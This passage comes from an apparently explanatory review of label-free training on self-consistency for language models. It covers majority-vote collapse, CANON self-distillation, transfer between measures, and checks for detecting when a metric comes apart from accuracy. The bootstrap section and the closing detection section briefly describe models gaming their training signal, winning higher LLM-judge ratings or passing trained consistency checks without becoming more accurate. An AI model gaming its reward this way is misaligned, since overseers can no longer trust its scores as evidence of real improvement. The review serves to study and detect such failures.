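With two possible answers and three samples per problem, F is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the preferred answer. If p starts at 0.55 on every problem, collapse takes a tenth as many problems as when it starts at 0.70. If p starts above about 0.79, a small shared bias shrinks and there is no collapse. This fits the finding that easy problems and better-trained models are less prone to collapse. In a small language model, removing the shared parameter prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory ranked individual runs of that model by risk but underestimated how often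 they would collapse.

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that repeatedly training a model on its own solutions can make it worse, even when they keep only the solutions that reach the known right answer. They attribute this to too few solutions to hard problems and too much repetitive reasoning.

### Learning from a consensus solution

Majority voting reduces each solution to a single number, 0 or 1. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) proposes CANON, which uses much more of the solution. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the software picks the one the model is most confident in among those that reach the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model reads this solution and computes the probability of each possible next word at every point in all 32 solutions. The model in training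 learns to match those probabilities without seeing the chosen solution.

Training Qwen3-4B with CANON on 83 competition problems without labels raised its accuracy on those same problems from 66.0% to 76.5%. Majority-vote rewards reached 70.3%, and a version of CANON whose teacher was given solutions checked against the answer key reached 76.9%. CANON took 1.2 hours of computing time on one processor, compared with 8.1 for majority-vote training. Qwen3-4B also improved on three sets of questions that it hadn't trained on. In a wider test, 34 of 35 combinations of model and question set improved.

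The content of the chosen solution affected accuracy. A teacher given only the final answer raised accuracy to 69.5%, and one given a solution to a different problem raised it to 69.9%.

The effect on a question depended on the majority answer before training. These results pool 1,493 cases, each with one model and one question:

| Majority answer before training | Cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
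|---|---|---|
| Right, with less than half the votes | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

CANON made the model worse only where the model was confidently wrong, which happened in under 3% of these cases. Other models make such errors far more often. In the earlier audit of GPT-4.1, about 37% of answers to graduate science questions were wrong and had a self-consistency score of at least 0.8.

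Gkountouras and colleagues argue that CANON does more than strengthen the model's existing preferences, because the majority vote became more accurate on four of the five question sets. This is weak evidence, since the gains were two questions on one set, one on each of two others, and about five on the fourth. The stronger evidence is that the model solved problems it had never solved before. On one set of 30 problems, the number it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 14 to 19.

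The frozen teacher has the same purpose as the fixed votes in the earlier experiments. When Gkountouras and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, training collapsed within a few updates. Repeating the procedure with a new frozen teacher added at most one point, and a third round made the model worse.

### Transfer between measures

If training on consistency makes a model better at seeking the truth, other measures of truth-seeking should improve too. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested this by training models on one measure and evaluating them on others, both in the same subject and in different ones. About half of these tests showed no improvement or got worse results. No training set-up improved forecast accuracy when forecasting was outside the training distribution.

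Training transferred well in only two cases. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models better at clearing up conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy in forecasting made their forecasts more consistent. The second result suggests that in forecasting, accuracy may lead to consistency more readily than consistency leads to accuracy. Training on the Brier score improved forecasts of the kind the model had trained on, but this method requires known outcomes.

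The essay also tries a "bootstrap" method for making free-text answers more consistent without changing the model's weights. The model answers a set of questions separately, then rewrites each answer many times with all the other questions and answers in its prompt. The essay describes this as equivalent to sampling sets of answers with a preference for high mutual predictability, so it serves the same purpose as Internal Coherence Maximization.

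The bootstrap improved one measure, the tendency to avoid useful answers because they might offend someone, and more rounds seemed to improve it further. But a language model judge scored this measure, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with people's. The essay says it is unclear whether that correlation would hold under optimisation, so part of the improvement may be higher ratings from the judge without better answers. The experiment in which repeated rewriting turned an explanation of photosynthesis into emotional prose is another reason for caution. The essay describes its results as preliminary.

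### The case for training on consistency

The best argument for training on consistency is that wrong votes may matter much less than expected. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each update adds up the effects of many questions. If the wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, while the right ones build up because they push partly in the same direction.

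In Qwen3-4B, they measured how similar two questions' pushes are, using a score that is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The average was about 0.02 for correct labels and 0.0002 for the errors that majority voting introduces. If an update covers 256 questions, 100 of them with wrong votes, and every push and every error has a size of 1, the correct pushes add up to about 41 and the errors to about 10. The errors become relatively smaller with larger batches.

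Wilson and colleagues found that the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average update from an answer key, within the margin of error, in all five models they tested. They estimate that in one batch, the update made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct labels made the update smaller but didn't change its direction.

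Together with CANON's results, this is a serious case for training on consistency in mathematics, where unlabelled problems are plentiful and errors vary. It also explains why majority-vote training can initially work as well as training with an answer key.

The case is much weaker if errors have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of labels using a rule based on response length, the similarity between errors rose to about 0.045 and the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Larger batches don't fix this, because shared errors build up as fast as the correct signal. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions.

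Their comparison also omits questions on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, because an answer key produces no update on those questions. But majority voting does produce an update when the samples are all wrong and disagree with one another, and that update always favours a wrong answer. The matching update directions therefore don't show that errors on the hardest questions cancel out.

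Moving in a good direction at each training step does not guarantee a good result. Training with the answer key produced a more accurate majority vote on new problems than training without it. Peize Ding's theory suggests one way that small differences could matter, which is that a shared bias too weak to affect one update can grow over hundreds of them.

### Detecting a metric that has come apart from accuracy

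The most reliable check is to set aside some labelled questions and measure accuracy on them throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues did this with 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on these as on their other test sets, so stopping there would have kept most of the improvement. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error on 174 questions is about 7 points, so this check can detect a collapse but may miss a slow decline. The labelled questions should come from the domain where researchers intend to use the model.

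Researchers can detect a collapse in performance earlier by checking the accuracy of the majority answers as well as the model's final performance. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the share of correct majority answers fell steadily before performance collapsed. Excluding the wrong majority answers from training kept performance stable, which suggests that they caused the collapse, but identifying them requires labels.

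He, Zuo and colleagues propose another measure, the number of updates before a model collapses, to predict how much the model would gain from training with an answer key. Calculating this number also requires an answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate. They nevertheless describe the measure as needing no labels.

Researchers can detect some warning signs without labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the reward and the difference between the trained and original models' word probabilities both jumped when accuracy collapsed. Researchers can also count how often the model gives the same final answer to unrelated questions, and check whether its answers follow from its reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B would have failed both checks on the science problems.

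A model can pass such checks and still get worse. Peize Ding added a reward for using a balanced mix of answers, which stopped the small model from giving one answer to everything, but it then collapsed in a different way and its accuracy still fell.

It also helps to keep some consistency checks out of training and test the model on them afterward. If a model improves only on the checks it was trained on, as ArbitrageForecaster did, it has probably learned to satisfy those checks without becoming more accurate about the world. Improvement on the held-out checks would be more encouraging, but a single bias shared across the model's answers could still make it consistent on all of them.

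Finally, a metric needs a new validation study after researchers train on it, even if the model has become more accurate. CANON raised the average share of votes for the majority answer from 0.68 to 0.81 on the 83 competition problems. As this share approaches 1 on every question, the self-consistency score becomes less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.
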